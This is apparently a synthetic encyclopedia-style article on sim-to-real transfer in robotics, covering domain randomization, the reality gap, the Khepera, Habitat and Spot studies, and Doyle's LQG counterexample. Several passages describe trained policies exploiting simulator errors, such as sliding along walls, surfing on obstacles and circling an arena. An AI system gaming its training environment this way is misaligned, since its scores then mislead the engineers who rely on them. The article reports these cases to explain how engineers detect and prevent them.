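# Sim-to-real transfer and domain randomization in robotics and control

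## How robots are trained in simulation and moved to hardware

Sim-to-real transfer means training a robot's controller in a computer simulation and then running it on a physical robot. Engineers use it for walking machines, drones, robot arms and robot hands, because practice in a simulator is inexpensive and a fall there breaks nothing. No simulator matches the real world exactly, so a controller that does well in simulation can fail on the physical robot. The best-known remedy is domain randomization. Engineers train the controller in thousands of slightly different simulators, with friction, weight or lighting set at random, and hope that these variations cover real-world conditions.

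### A walking robot as an example

ANYmal is a dog-sized, four-legged robot from the company ANYbotics. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained a policy that lets it cross slopes, stairs and scattered obstacles. A policy is the function that turns what a robot observes into its next action. This one is a neural network that runs 50 times a second. Its inputs are the speed and tilt of the body, the position and velocity of each joint, its own previous output, and 108 measurements of the height of the surrounding ground. It outputs target positions for the joints, which a simpler controller converts into motor torques.

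Reinforcement learning produces such a policy. A program tries actions, scores the results with a number called the reward, and adjusts the network so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Rudin and colleagues add up nine reward terms at every time step. A main term compares the robot's horizontal velocity with the commanded one and equals $\exp(-e^2/0.25)$ before weighting, where $e$ is the error in metres per second. A perfect match scores 1, and an error of half a metre per second scores about 0.37. Other terms subtract points for bouncing, high torques, jerky commands and leg collisions, and one adds points for long steps. Although no term describes a gait, training produced a trot every time. The trot often had a dragging leg or an odd body height until the researchers retuned the weights.

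The simulator computes how the robot and the ground push on each other over a short interval, then repeats the calculation for the next one. Rudin and colleagues ran 4,096 copies of ANYmal simultaneously on one graphics card. Each copy practised in episodes, which ended when its body hit the ground or after 20 seconds. Copies that crossed their patch of terrain moved up to a harder one. Each copy took 24 control steps, about half a second of walking, between updates of the network. The full training run of 1,500 updates took under 20 minutes and totalled about 147 million steps, equivalent to one robot walking continuously for 34 days.

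Training has since become even faster. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained simulated humanoids to walk in 15 minutes on one consumer graphics card, then ran the resulting controllers on two models of real humanoid. In *XMimic and XSoma*, Bohlinger and Peters (November 2026) cut simulated humanoid training to under one minute on four data-centre graphics cards.

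Besides being fast, simulators let a robot learn by trial and error without the risks of failing on hardware. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that real attempts use time, equipment, energy and human effort, and that a failed attempt can break something or leave the robot in a situation where its plan no longer works. A simulator also gives the training program privileged information, meaning facts that the real robot cannot sense, such as the exact friction under each foot.

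### The reality gap and the performance gap

The reality gap is the difference between the simulated and the real environment in dynamics, sensing, actuation and system design. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey of the field, put its dynamics part into a formula. Take a situation $s$ and an action $a$. The simulator gives one probability distribution over what happens next, $T_{\text{sim}}$, and the real world gives another, $T_{\text{real}}$. The gap is the average distance between them:

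$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \mathcal{M}_r}\Big[D\big(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\big\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{M}_r$ is the real environment, $D$ is any measure of how much two distributions differ, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over situations and actions that occur in reality. A second formula of the same form compares simulated and real sensor readings.

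The performance gap concerns a single policy $\pi$. Write $J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)$ for the total reward that the policy collects on average in environment $\mathcal{M}$, with later rewards counting slightly less than earlier ones. Then the performance gap is the difference between its score in the simulator $\mathcal{M}_s$ and its score in reality:

$$G_{\text{perf}} = \big|\,J_{\mathcal{M}_s}(\pi) - J_{\mathcal{M}_r}(\pi)\,\big|$$

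The performance gap can be small even when the reality gap is large, because many of the simulator's errors may involve situations that the policy never encounters. For example, inaccurate physics for a robot sliding on its back does not harm a policy that keeps the robot on its feet. Feedback can correct much of the remaining error. If a foot slips further on the real robot than in simulation, the robot senses the tilt a fiftieth of a second later and can correct it with its next action. Aljalbout and colleagues conclude that an exact copy of the world is neither achievable nor necessary. They cite work on learned physics models in which accuracy near high-scoring behaviour gave better control than uniform accuracy.

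A slight error in the simulator can cause a policy that depends on it to fail on a real robot. Training tends to produce policies that exploit such errors, because it keeps any behaviour that raises the simulated score. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) note in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* that learned policies are prone to exploit quirks of a simulator in ways that no real robot could reproduce.

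Engineers want a policy that scores well on the real robot, and the gap between simulated and real performance shows how far they can trust the simulated score. Aljalbout and colleagues define the aim of transfer as making this gap as small as possible. That aim is too weak on its own, because a policy that leaves the robot lying on the floor scores equally badly in simulation and on hardware, so its gap is zero.

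Rudin and colleagues transferred ANYmal's policy to the hardware zero-shot, meaning without further training on the real system. In simulation, the robot had climbed 20-centimetre steps with nearly 100% success. The real robot also walked up and down stairs, but it was less reliable because it had to build its map of the ground from laser scans, and the map contained errors. The researchers therefore capped the commanded speed at 0.6 metres per second. They describe and film the hardware runs but report no success rate, so the size of the performance gap is unknown.

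### Training on many simulators

Let $\xi$ stand for the list of a simulator's adjustable parameters, such as masses and friction coefficients, and let $\xi_0$ be the engineers' best estimate of them. Ordinary training looks for the policy with the highest score in that one simulator:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; J_{\mathcal{M}(\xi_0)}(\pi)$$

Domain randomization replaces the estimate with a probability distribution $p(\xi)$ and looks for the policy with the highest average score over the simulators that the distribution generates:

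$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}\big[\,J_{\mathcal{M}(\xi)}(\pi)\,\big]$$

The randomization range is the set of values from which the parameters are drawn. Randomizing them requires only a small change to the training program, which draws a new $\xi$ at the start of each episode. Peng and colleagues varied 95 parameters this way for a robot arm that pushes a puck to a target, and the policy worked on the real arm without any training on it. Rudin and colleagues randomized much less. They drew the ground friction between 0.5 and 1.25, shoved the simulated robots every ten seconds, and added sensor noise at levels based on measurements from the real robot.

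A hypothetical example shows the trade-off in the second objective. Suppose policy A scores 100 on a floor with friction 0.9 and 20 on a floor with friction 0.5, while policy B scores 80 on both. Training only at 0.9 selects A, while training on both values with equal probability selects B, which averages 80 to A's 60. If the real floor has friction 0.5, A scores 80 points lower than it did in simulation, and B loses nothing. If the real friction is 0.9, B scores 20 points less than A would have. This loss grows as the range of friction values widens, and *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (2023) describes overly conservative policies as a notorious result of excessive randomization. A policy can also have a high average score but fail badly in a simulator that is rarely sampled, which is why robust control, an older branch of control theory, designs for the worst case instead.

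System identification also narrows the gap between simulation and hardware, by estimating the real system's parameters from measurements so that engineers can match the simulator to it. If no parameter values fit because the simulator's equations are wrong, engineers can add a residual model, a correction learned from the simulator's errors on real data. Domain adaptation makes simulated and real observations look alike by altering the images or aligning the features that a network computes from them.

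In online adaptation, the policy adjusts while it runs, and the simulator stays unchanged. The policy infers what kind of system it is controlling from its recent observations and actions. Repeated slipping, for instance, is evidence of low friction. Peng and colleagues' puck-pushing policy had a memory for this purpose, so it combined online adaptation with randomization. Fine-tuning continues training a simulation-trained policy on data from the real system, and co-training trains one policy on simulated and real data together.

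Domain randomization can vary only the parameters that the simulator includes. Widening their ranges does not capture unmodeled factors, which affect the real system but have no counterpart in the simulator. For example, if motors weaken as they heat up and the simulator does not model temperature, there is no temperature parameter to vary.

### The Khepera experiments

Using randomness to cross the gap between simulation and hardware is older than deep learning. In the early 1990s, several groups used artificial evolution to develop robot controllers. They scored a population of small neural networks on a task, let the better ones reproduce with mutations, and repeated the process. This was slow on real robots, and simulation had a poor reputation. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had warned of "a near certainty" that programs that worked on simulated robots would fail completely on real ones.

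In *Noise and the reality gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) at the University of Sussex tested how noise in a simulator affects transfer to a real robot. They built the simulator from careful measurements of a Khepera, a two-wheeled cylindrical robot 5.8 centimetres across with eight infrared sensors, and evolved controllers for two tasks, avoiding obstacles and driving toward a lamp. The simulated sensors and motors had either no noise, the amount measured on the robot, or double that amount. After five runs for each combination of task and noise level, the researchers loaded the evolved controllers onto the real Khepera and scored out of ten how closely its behaviour matched the simulation.

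| Simulated noise | Match, obstacle avoidance | Match, light seeking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Double | 6.8 | 5.4 |

The researchers assigned the marks by their own judgment, and single runs varied widely around these averages. The individual failures are more informative because Jakobi and colleagues could trace their causes. One controller evolved without noise turned exactly ninety degrees at every wall, so it circled the simulated arena forever and scored highly. Real turns are never exactly ninety degrees, so the physical robot drifted off the circuit, and it ran into things because the controller did not use the sensors on one side.

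Controllers evolved with too much simulated noise could also come to depend on it. One light-seeking controller from the double-noise runs used two sensors, each driving the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot faced the lamp directly, neither sensor received enough light to trigger its wheel, but in simulation the noise kept pushing their readings over the threshold, so the robot rolled forward. The real Khepera's sensors were less noisy, so the robot jittered from side to side, sometimes backed away into the wall, and scored 2 out of 10.

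These results gave little support to Husbands and Harvey's earlier conjecture that extra noise would blur a simulator's faults. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, attributed this to the extra noise being present in every trial, which let a controller depend on it as on any other fixed feature. He proposed changing the simulator from one trial to the next. The designer first lists the few interactions between robot and world that the task needs, models them roughly, and varies them a little. Everything else in the simulator is invented, and the designer varies it so much that no controller relying on it can score well consistently. Under this hypothesis, the simulator's accuracy hardly matters, provided that evolution still finds a controller able to cope with all the variation.

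Jakobi's demonstration used a T-shaped maze. The Khepera drove down a corridor, passed a lamp on one side, and had to turn to that side at the junction. The simulator, about 300 lines of code, contained no junction. When the simulated robot reached the end of the corridor, the program moved it into the middle of a second corridor, facing the wall. The real maze had an opening behind the robot at that position, but the simulator had a solid wall, so Jakobi made the sensor readings from that stretch of wall high, low or random from trial to trial. The simulated corridors varied in width from 13 to 23 centimetres. Evolving the controller took about four hours and simulated the equivalent of 17 months of driving. The controller turned correctly in all 60 real trials, including 20 in a corridor 11 centimetres wide, narrower than any in its training.

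This is effectively domain randomization, although Jakobi did not call it that, and the robot showed no visible loss of performance despite a large reality gap. The method depends on the designer knowing which parts of the simulator not to trust. Jakobi called identifying them the hardest part, since many are side effects of the programming and are easy to miss. The test environment, a corridor and a lamp, was also very simple.

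### Practice in 2026

Zero-shot transfer has become routine for walking robots. According to the review *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (2026), training entirely in simulation is a widely used way to develop walking controllers, and combining randomization with system identification removes the need for further training on the robot. *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), from the American robot maker Figure, shows ten of the company's humanoids walking on one simulation-trained network with no adjustment to individual machines. Figure credits randomization and a fast control loop on the robot that corrects torque errors, but reports no data on falls.

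Transfer is harder for robot hands, and *Closing the Reality Gap* (2025), from ByteDance's research team Seed, explains why. A hand touches an object at many points at once, the object may be soft, and simulators built for rigid bodies handle such contact poorly. Simulating detailed touch sensing at the speed reinforcement learning needs takes a lot of computation. Most commercial hands also lack torque sensors in the joints, so the policy has to work from motor current. The team used a fast approximation of touch, calibrated current against torque, and randomized the motors' imperfections. Its policies then ran zero-shot on a real five-fingered hand, gripping with a commanded force and rotating objects in the grasp.

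This kind of success does not yet extend to contact-rich tasks in general, such as pushing, sliding or fitting parts together. *ConCent* (June 2026) reports that system identification and randomization often fail on these tasks. Its method for inserting parts adjusts the simulated contacts to match one demonstration on the real robot, then restricts the policy to contacts like those in the demonstration.

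## Where simulators go wrong: navigation robots and simulated walls

Inaccurate simulation of contact can cause problems even when the robot's job is to avoid touching anything. The 2019 Habitat Challenge, a competition for indoor navigation policies, ranked its entrants entirely in Habitat, a simulator that uses 3D scans of real buildings. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) tested whether such a ranking would hold on a physical robot. With the competition's settings, simulated success rates barely predicted real ones, largely because of how Habitat handled collisions with walls.

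### Nine policies in a room and its replica

The task was to reach a given point in an unfamiliar room. The policy received camera images and the distance and direction of the goal. At each step, the robot drove forward 25 centimetres, turned 30 degrees left or right, or stopped. A run succeeded if the robot stopped within 20 centimetres of the goal. The researchers used a LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot, in a 6.5 by 10 metre room. They arranged cardboard boxes in three layouts, scanned each layout with a 3D camera, and loaded the scans into Habitat.

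They trained nine policies by reinforcement learning in scans of 72 other buildings, for 500 million steps each. The policies differed in their input (depth images, colour images, or depth estimated from colour) and in the simulator settings used during training. Each policy drove five routes in each layout, three times in the real room and three times in its simulated replica, for 810 runs in total. The real runs took about 40 hours and the simulated runs took under a minute.

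Besides the success rate, Kadian and colleagues used a score called SPL, short for success weighted by path length. A failed run scores 0, and a successful run scores the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken.

With the competition's settings, all but one of the policies had simulated success rates close to 100%, while their real success rates varied widely. The researchers traced much of the difference to Habitat's collision rule, which slid the simulated robot along a wall when it hit at an angle instead of stopping it. Many simulators and video games use this rule because it gives a human player smooth control. The policies learned to take shortcuts by sliding along walls. The real LoCoBot has bump sensors that stop it on contact, so the same command did not move it forward. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line from start to end, which could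 pass through a wall, so it measured some simulated routes as shorter than the shortest possible route.

### The sim-to-real correlation coefficient

To measure how well simulated scores predict real ones, Kadian and colleagues defined the sim-to-real correlation coefficient, or SRCC. Let $s_i$ and $r_i$ be the simulated and real scores of policy $i$, and let $\bar{s}$ and $\bar{r}$ be the averages over all $n$ policies. Then

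$$\text{SRCC} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-\bar{s})(r_i-\bar{r})}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-\bar{s})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i-\bar{r})^2}}$$

This is the ordinary Pearson correlation. It equals 1 when the policies lie on a rising straight line in a plot of real against simulated scores, and it is near 0 when the simulated scores give no linear indication of the real ones. The nine policies had these SPL scores:

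| Input | Motion noise in training | Sliding in training | Real robot | Simulator, sliding on | Simulator, sliding off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 0.5 | off | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Depth | 1.0 | off | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Estimated depth | 0.5 | off | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Estimated depth | 1.0 | off | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Colour | 0.5 | off | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Colour | 1.0 | off | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
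| Depth | 0 | on | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Estimated depth | 0 | on | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Colour | 0 | on | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

With sliding on, the numerator of the formula is 0.089 and the denominator 0.147, so the SRCC is about 0.6. With sliding off, they are 0.114 and 0.130, and the SRCC rises to about 0.87. The SRCC for success rates rose much more, from 0.18 to 0.844. The simulator put nine of the 36 pairs of policies in the wrong order by SPL with sliding on, and five with it off. For example, with sliding on, the colour policy trained with full noise beat the depth policy trained with half noise by 0.69 to 0.64 in simulation, but lost by 0.44 to 0.59 on the real robot. With sliding off, it lost in simulation too.

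The figure of 0.844 is probably optimistic for new policies, because Kadian and colleagues tried 22 combinations of settings, with sliding on or off and eleven levels of motion noise, and kept the one with the highest correlation for these same nine policies in this same room. Turning off sliding also has a physical justification, since the real robot does not slide. The best noise level was zero, which is harder to justify because real wheels never move a robot exactly as commanded. The researchers suggest that their noise model, which came from the developers of the robot's software, did not match actual conditions.

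However, training with noise seems to have helped. For each of the three kinds of input, the policy trained with full noise scored 0.11 to 0.15 higher on the real robot than the one trained with half noise. This is weak evidence, because there was only one policy per setting, but it suggests that the best simulator for training a policy may not be the best one for testing it.

### How training finds a simulator's errors

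Because training keeps any behaviour that raises the simulated score, a longer and broader search is more likely to find the rare behaviours that the simulator scores far too highly. Kadian and colleagues mention two earlier cases. Simulated creatures meant to evolve walking instead evolved to be tall, and moved by falling over and somersaulting. Agents in OpenAI's hide-and-seek game found a fault in the physics engine that let them "surf" on top of obstacles. The Khepera controller that circled its arena with perfect ninety-degree turns had found the same kind of error.

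The table roughly indicates how much of the sliding problem came from learning. Switching sliding on raised simulated scores by an average of 0.20 for the three policies trained with it and 0.13 for the six trained without it. So a good part of the inflation came from a lenient rule that helped any policy prone to hitting walls, and the rest may have come from policies learning to exploit it. On the real LoCoBot, the three policies trained with sliding averaged 0.61, against 0.55 for the other six. The sliding error therefore did more harm to the ranking of policies than to the robots' driving in this experiment, although Kadian and colleagues may be right that the manoeuvre itself makes policies "fail disastrously" on a real robot.

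Lenient collision rules are still common. *Revealing and Bridging the Physical Executability Gap in Vision-Language Navigation* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines robots that follow written directions through a building. When the contact rule was changed from sliding to blocking, with the policies and routes kept fixed, existing systems performed worse. Under the strict rule, two recent systems, StreamVLN and JanusVLN, made 68 and 78 contacts per 100 steps. He and colleagues then retrained part of a third system, DualVLN, under the strict rule with penalties for contact. Its contacts fell from 34 to 13 per 100 steps, while its success rate stayed about the same. On a real four-legged robot, the share of runs that reached the goal without contact rose from 80% to 95% in a hallway, from 55% to 65% in a bedroom, and from 30% to 45% between rooms. With 20 runs per setting, each gain amounts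 to two or three runs.

Sliding is only one of several idealizations in this field. In *Rethinking the Embodied Gap in Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) moved existing navigation models into a simulator with full robot bodies that could fall over or get stuck, and success rates dropped by a relative 34%. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) found that collisions were a dominant cause of failure in hardware tests.

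A simulator can also be too strict. *GASE* (2026), which builds simulated scenes from scans, reports lower navigation success in simulation than on the real robot because simulated collisions have harsher consequences. These errors are less dangerous because training does not reward a policy for exploiting them, but the policy may learn to avoid gaps that the real robot could drive through.

### The physical sources of the gap

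Aljalbout and colleagues list the causes of the reality gap and give a typical failure for each. Contact is among the most important causes. Real materials deform under pressure, friction changes with speed, and two surfaces can alternate between sticking, slipping and separating. To save computation, simulators use contact at single points, simplified friction laws, or imaginary springs and dampers between surfaces. If a policy learned to grasp with such a model, real objects can slip out of the gripper.

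Most simulators treat bodies as rigid. Real robot frames bend and vibrate under load, joints are slightly springy, and many objects are soft, so a policy may behave unexpectedly when something deforms. Simulated shapes can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues found that errors in the 3D reconstruction of their 90 scanned buildings had left holes in the floors where a simulated robot's legs could get stuck. They and a group of volunteers had to repair the holes by hand.

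Wrong mass and friction values make a policy overshoot or undershoot. If an object is 20% heavier than its simulated copy, the same push accelerates it 17% less. These values are hard to measure precisely, and some change over time.

Time-stepping causes errors even when the equations and parameters are right. A simulator advances in small time steps and treats the forces as constant during each one. Euler's method, the simplest, calculates each step from the position and velocity at its start. If a weight swings on a frictionless spring about 1.6 times a second, this method wrongly adds energy, and at 240 steps per second the swing grows by about 23% every second. Physics engines generally use more stable methods, but small errors can still build up over a long task. Shorter steps reduce these errors but slow the simulation.

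Simulators also misrepresent how motors turn the policy's commands into motion. A simulated motor usually delivers exactly the requested torque, without delay. A real motor lags, doesn't respond to very small commands, and has backlash, a little free play between gear teeth that the motor must take up before the joint moves. As a result, the real robot's motion can be jerky, late or unstable, especially at high speed. Engineers sometimes replace the simulator's ideal motor with a model learned from measurements, as a later section describes for ANYmal.

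Robots usually also have a low-level controller between the policy and the motors, often with filters and limits that the manufacturer does not disclose. These can change a command so that it produces a different motion than it did in training. The motor electronics add a short delay and round off small commands, which causes jitter at very low speeds.

Battery voltage sags when the motors draw a large current, and the available torque falls with it. A robot that accelerates hard may therefore get less torque than its policy commanded. Simulators rarely include this effect, because it depends on the battery's temperature, age and recent use. Messages between the robot's computers can also arrive late or get lost. Many robots respond to a long interruption by slowing to a safe stop, a behaviour absent from the policy's training. The LoCoBot's bump sensors are another safety mechanism that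 the simulator left out.

A common shortcut in simulating sensors is to add independent Gaussian noise of a fixed size to every reading. Errors in a real depth camera grow with distance, depend on the surface, persist from one frame to the next, and leave gaps along the edges of objects. A policy that learns to average out the simulated noise can still fail on the real errors. Kadian and colleagues met a related problem with position. In Habitat, the robot always had its exact position. The real LoCoBot estimated its position from its wheels and motion sensors, and was off by about 40 centimetres on average, twice the distance that counted as success. They replaced the robot's arm with a laser scanner, which cut the error to 7 centimetres. The section on Google's grasping robots covers other differences between rendered and camera images.

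Wear and heat change the robot. Parts loosen, gear play increases, and motors, sensors and batteries perform differently as they warm up. A robot that worked on the first day can drift or start to vibrate months later, even with the same policy and software.

### Whether a more detailed simulator is better

Adding physical detail to a simulator can make transfer worse, as Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) found in *Rethinking Sim2Real*. They trained navigation policies for four-legged robots at two levels of simulation detail, using the same kind of task as the Habitat study. In the detailed version, the policy chose a walking velocity, a controller turned it into joint torques 240 times a second, and a physics engine computed the forces on the legs. The simple version left out leg physics and, once a second, moved the robot's body directly to where the chosen velocity would take it.

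The researchers tested the policies in a furnished office lobby on Spot, a Boston Dynamics robot with its own undisclosed walking controller. Policies trained in the simple simulator reached the goal in all 15 runs. Those trained in the detailed version of Habitat succeeded in 40% of their runs, and those trained in the detailed version of a second simulator, iGibson, in about 67%. The detailed Habitat policies also issued 108 commands per run on average, compared with 26 for policies from the simple simulator, and came within 20 centimetres of an obstacle 41 times, compared with 3.

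Truong and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that policies overfit to the simulated physics. For a smaller robot, the A1, policies trained with detailed physics in Habitat succeeded in 50% of runs there but in only 22% in iGibson, although both simulators use the same physics engine. The second is that detailed simulation is slower. In one comparison, the simple simulator provided 500 million steps of practice in three days, while the detailed one provided 50 million in seven. The experiments do not separate the two causes, because no policy was trained with detailed physics for 500 million steps. Speed may matter less now, since the ANYmal training run described earlier simulated 147 million steps of leg physics in under 20 minutes, though without camera images.

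The simple simulator was accurate about collisions, which mattered. If a move would have ended in one, the robot stayed where it was, so there was no sliding to exploit. Adding realistic movement errors also helped. The researchers measured how far Spot's actual velocity differed from the commanded one in 6,000 samples and added errors of that size in training, which raised path efficiency on the real robot by about five percentage points. This agrees with Jakobi's approach of modelling the few interactions that a task needs and leaving out the rest. It worked here because Spot's own controller moved the legs. Truong and colleagues say that learning to walk, or to handle objects with fingers, requires detailed physics.

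### How well simulated scores predict real ones

For testing policies rather than training them, the evidence favours simulators that closely match the real setup. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) compared robot vision systems' scores on a general simulated benchmark with their scores on real robots. The SRCC was −0.475, meaning that systems with higher simulated scores tended to do worse on hardware. With simulated versions of the actual test setups, the SRCC was 0.895.

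Much of the newer work concerns vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested five of them on nine tabletop tasks, with 1,115 runs on a real arm and 11,800 in three simulators. The average correlation between simulated and real results was 0.79 for the simulator REALM, 0.73 for VLA-Arena and 0.40 for SIMPLER. The correlations varied widely between test conditions. VLA-Arena's was 0.99 when the researchers reworded the instructions, but 0.24 when they changed the lighting or blurred the image. On the real arm, unfamiliar objects reduced performance the most, followed by changes in layout, and only REALM reproduced that order. Each correlation is based on only five models, with five real runs per task and condition, so small differences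 between simulators mean little.

In the same study, the researchers fine-tuned the policies on a few demonstrations from REALM before testing them there. With ten demonstrations per task, the simulated results predicted the real ones better. With twenty, the simulator was a less accurate guide to which changes hurt a policy than it had been without fine-tuning. The researchers think the policies had begun to fit the simulator's narrow tasks, which is a milder form of what happened in Habitat.

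A simulator can rank policies correctly but badly misestimate how often they succeed. Hickok (2026), in *SO-101 Bench*, ran five policies on an inexpensive robot arm and in a simulated copy of the setup. The two rankings were identical, which has a 1 in 120 chance of happening at random, yet the simulator overstated success by 9 to 31 percentage points. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success was 7 to 14 points too low in all but one case. In *SimFoundry* (2026), one policy stacked dishes successfully in every real trial but in only 34% of simulated ones. The correlation between simulated and real success on that task was still 0.88 across the three policies tested, because correlation is unaffected by a constant offset or change of scale. Such a simulator can help an engineer choose between two policies, but it can't show whether a robot will drop a plate once in ten attempts or once in a thousand.

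A policy can behave differently in simulation and in the real world even when its success rates match. In *X2Real* (2026), a policy put a spoon into a bowl in 100% of real trials and 80% of simulated ones, but it did so differently in the two settings.

Some groups now replace the physics engine with a video model, a network that predicts the next camera image from the current one and the robot's action. In *RoboWorld* (2026), such a model closely reproduced a real-world ranking of eight policies, and the agreement improved with more trials. But Hickok cites work in which publicly released models often predicted success for runs that had failed. Such errors are especially a problem because a policy trained inside the model would be rewarded for exploiting them.

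*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), an overview of the field, describes SureSim, a method that combines many simulated runs with a few pairs of matched simulated and real runs to calculate a confidence interval for the real success rate. The better the simulated runs predict the real outcomes in the matched pairs, the more they narrow the interval. Where the correlation was low, adding simulated runs gave no more precision than the real runs alone.

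## Doyle's 1978 counterexample and robust control

Control engineers were dealing with inaccurate models long before robots learned in simulators. They design a controller from equations that describe a machine, and the equations are never exactly right. By the 1970s they could calculate the best possible controller for a wide class of equations, but nobody had settled whether it would tolerate small errors in them. Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, used a counterexample to show that this tolerance is not guaranteed.

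### The linear quadratic regulator

Let the vector $x$ list the quantities that describe a machine's state, such as positions and velocities relative to their targets, and let $u$ be the motor command. The linear quadratic regulator, or LQR, applies to a machine that obeys $\dot{x} = Ax + Bu$, where $A$ and $B$ are fixed matrices. It minimizes the total cost

$$\int_0^\infty \big(x^\top Q x + u^\top R u\big)\,dt$$

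The matrix $Q$ sets the penalty for being off target, and $R$ sets the penalty for effort. The best controller multiplies the state by a fixed matrix, $u = -Lx$, and engineers find $L$ by solving a standard matrix equation.

Stability margins describe how much error a controller tolerates before the system becomes unstable, meaning that small deviations grow. The gain margin is the range of factors by which the motor's response can differ from the model. The phase margin is the extra lag the system can tolerate, expressed as an angle, with 360 degrees for a full cycle of oscillation. LQR guarantees generous margins on every system it applies to. With one motor, the motor's response can be anything above half the modeled response, and the extra lag can approach 60 degrees.

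This guarantee requires exact measurements of the whole state. Real sensors are noisy and usually measure only part of it, so engineers add a Kalman filter. The filter runs a copy of the model alongside the machine, predicts each sensor reading, and corrects its estimate of the state, $\hat{x}$, by a multiple of the prediction error. The controller then applies $u = -L\hat{x}$, using the estimate in place of the true state. The combination is called the linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) controller.

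If the model is exact and the noise is Gaussian, LQG has the lowest expected cost of any controller that uses the same measurements. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, proves this and shows that combining a stable regulator with a stable filter gives a stable system. The proof relies on the command having the same effect on the real machine as on the filter's model, so that it cancels out of the difference between the true and estimated states.

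### A two-state system with almost no margin

Doyle's example has two state variables, one motor and one sensor:

$$\dot{x}_1 = x_1 + x_2 + w, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = x_2 + u + w, \qquad y = x_1 + v$$

Without control, any deviation grows exponentially. The disturbance $w$ is random noise of intensity $\sigma$, and the sensor noise $v$ has intensity 1. The controller is designed to minimize the integral of $q(x_1+x_2)^2 + u^2$. The optimal command is $u = -f(\hat{x}_1 + \hat{x}_2)$, with $f = 2+\sqrt{4+q}$. The optimal filter corrects both estimates by $d$ times the prediction error, with $d = 2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}$.

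Now suppose that the real motor multiplies every command by $m$, while the filter's model still uses a factor of 1. Tu (2017) works through the algebra. The machine and the filter together have four variables, and they can be stable only if every coefficient of a fourth-degree polynomial is positive. Two of the coefficients depend on $m$, which gives the conditions

$$d+f-4+2(m-1)df > 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1+(1-m)df > 0$$

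The second condition fails once $m$ exceeds $1 + 1/(df)$. With $q = \sigma = 1$, that limit is 1.056, and a full stability test gives a lower limit of 0.92. A motor 6% stronger or 8% weaker than its model therefore makes the optimal controller unstable. Larger values of $q$ and $\sigma$ shrink the margin toward zero in both directions. When $f$ and $d$ are both 10,000, increasing $m$ from 1 by slightly more than one part in 100 million causes instability. No choice of $q$ and $\sigma$ raises the upper limit to $1 + 1/16$, because $f$ and $d$ are always above 4.

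The filter causes the whole loss. If the controller could measure both variables exactly, the same system would be stable for every $m$ above $2/f$, which is always less than one half. With the filter and a wrong motor gain, the cancellation in Lee's proof fails. The machine receives $m$ times the command, but the filter's model receives the command itself, so every command adds to the estimation error, which then produces further wrong commands.

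Doyle also notes that the margins shrink when the designer penalizes effort less or assumes more disturbance noise, although engineers often used both as rules of thumb for making a design less sensitive. The noise $w$ changes from moment to moment, whereas an error in the motor gain stays constant. Jakobi drew a similar distinction in his work on the Khepera robot, between noise within every trial and changes from one trial to the next.

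Doyle concluded that designers have to check the margins of each LQG controller, though he did not claim that every one is fragile. He also suggested designing the filter for fictitious noise, and in this example that can work. If the designer assumes very large noise that enters only through the motor, the margins return almost to those of the regulator.

### Designing for a set of plants

Robust control replaces the single model with a set of possible plants (a plant is the system being controlled) and requires one controller to stabilize all of them. Engineers often describe the set by writing the real plant as $P(1 + W\Delta)$, where $P$ is the model, $W$ is the largest relative error they expect at each frequency, and $\Delta$ is any stable system with a gain of at most 1. A system's gain is the largest ratio of the size of its output signal to that of its input signal.

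The small-gain condition then guarantees stability. If signals shrink each time they travel around a feedback loop, they die out, whatever their timing. For a controller $C$, this requires

$$|W(j\omega)\,T(j\omega)| < 1 \ \text{ at every frequency } \omega, \qquad T = \frac{PC}{1+PC}$$

At a frequency where the model may be wrong by 50%, $T$ has to stay below 2, and where it may be wrong by 500%, $T$ has to stay below 0.2, so the controller should hardly react at that frequency. Models are usually worst at high frequencies, where bending, motor lag and delays matter most, so a robust controller has to react only weakly to fast signals.

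Policies trained by reinforcement learning often do the opposite. In *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, Xu and Tran (2026) trained a network to swing up a pendulum hinged to a motorized cart. The network succeeded in simulation, but on the real cart it switched the motor between nearly −10 and +10 volts in less than a twentieth of a second, and the plastic wheel slipped and broke within about two seconds. Xu and Tran then filtered fast changes out of the commands, randomized the parameters to which the simulation was most sensitive, and widened the randomization range gradually during training. The new policy swung the pendulum up in all their hardware experiments.

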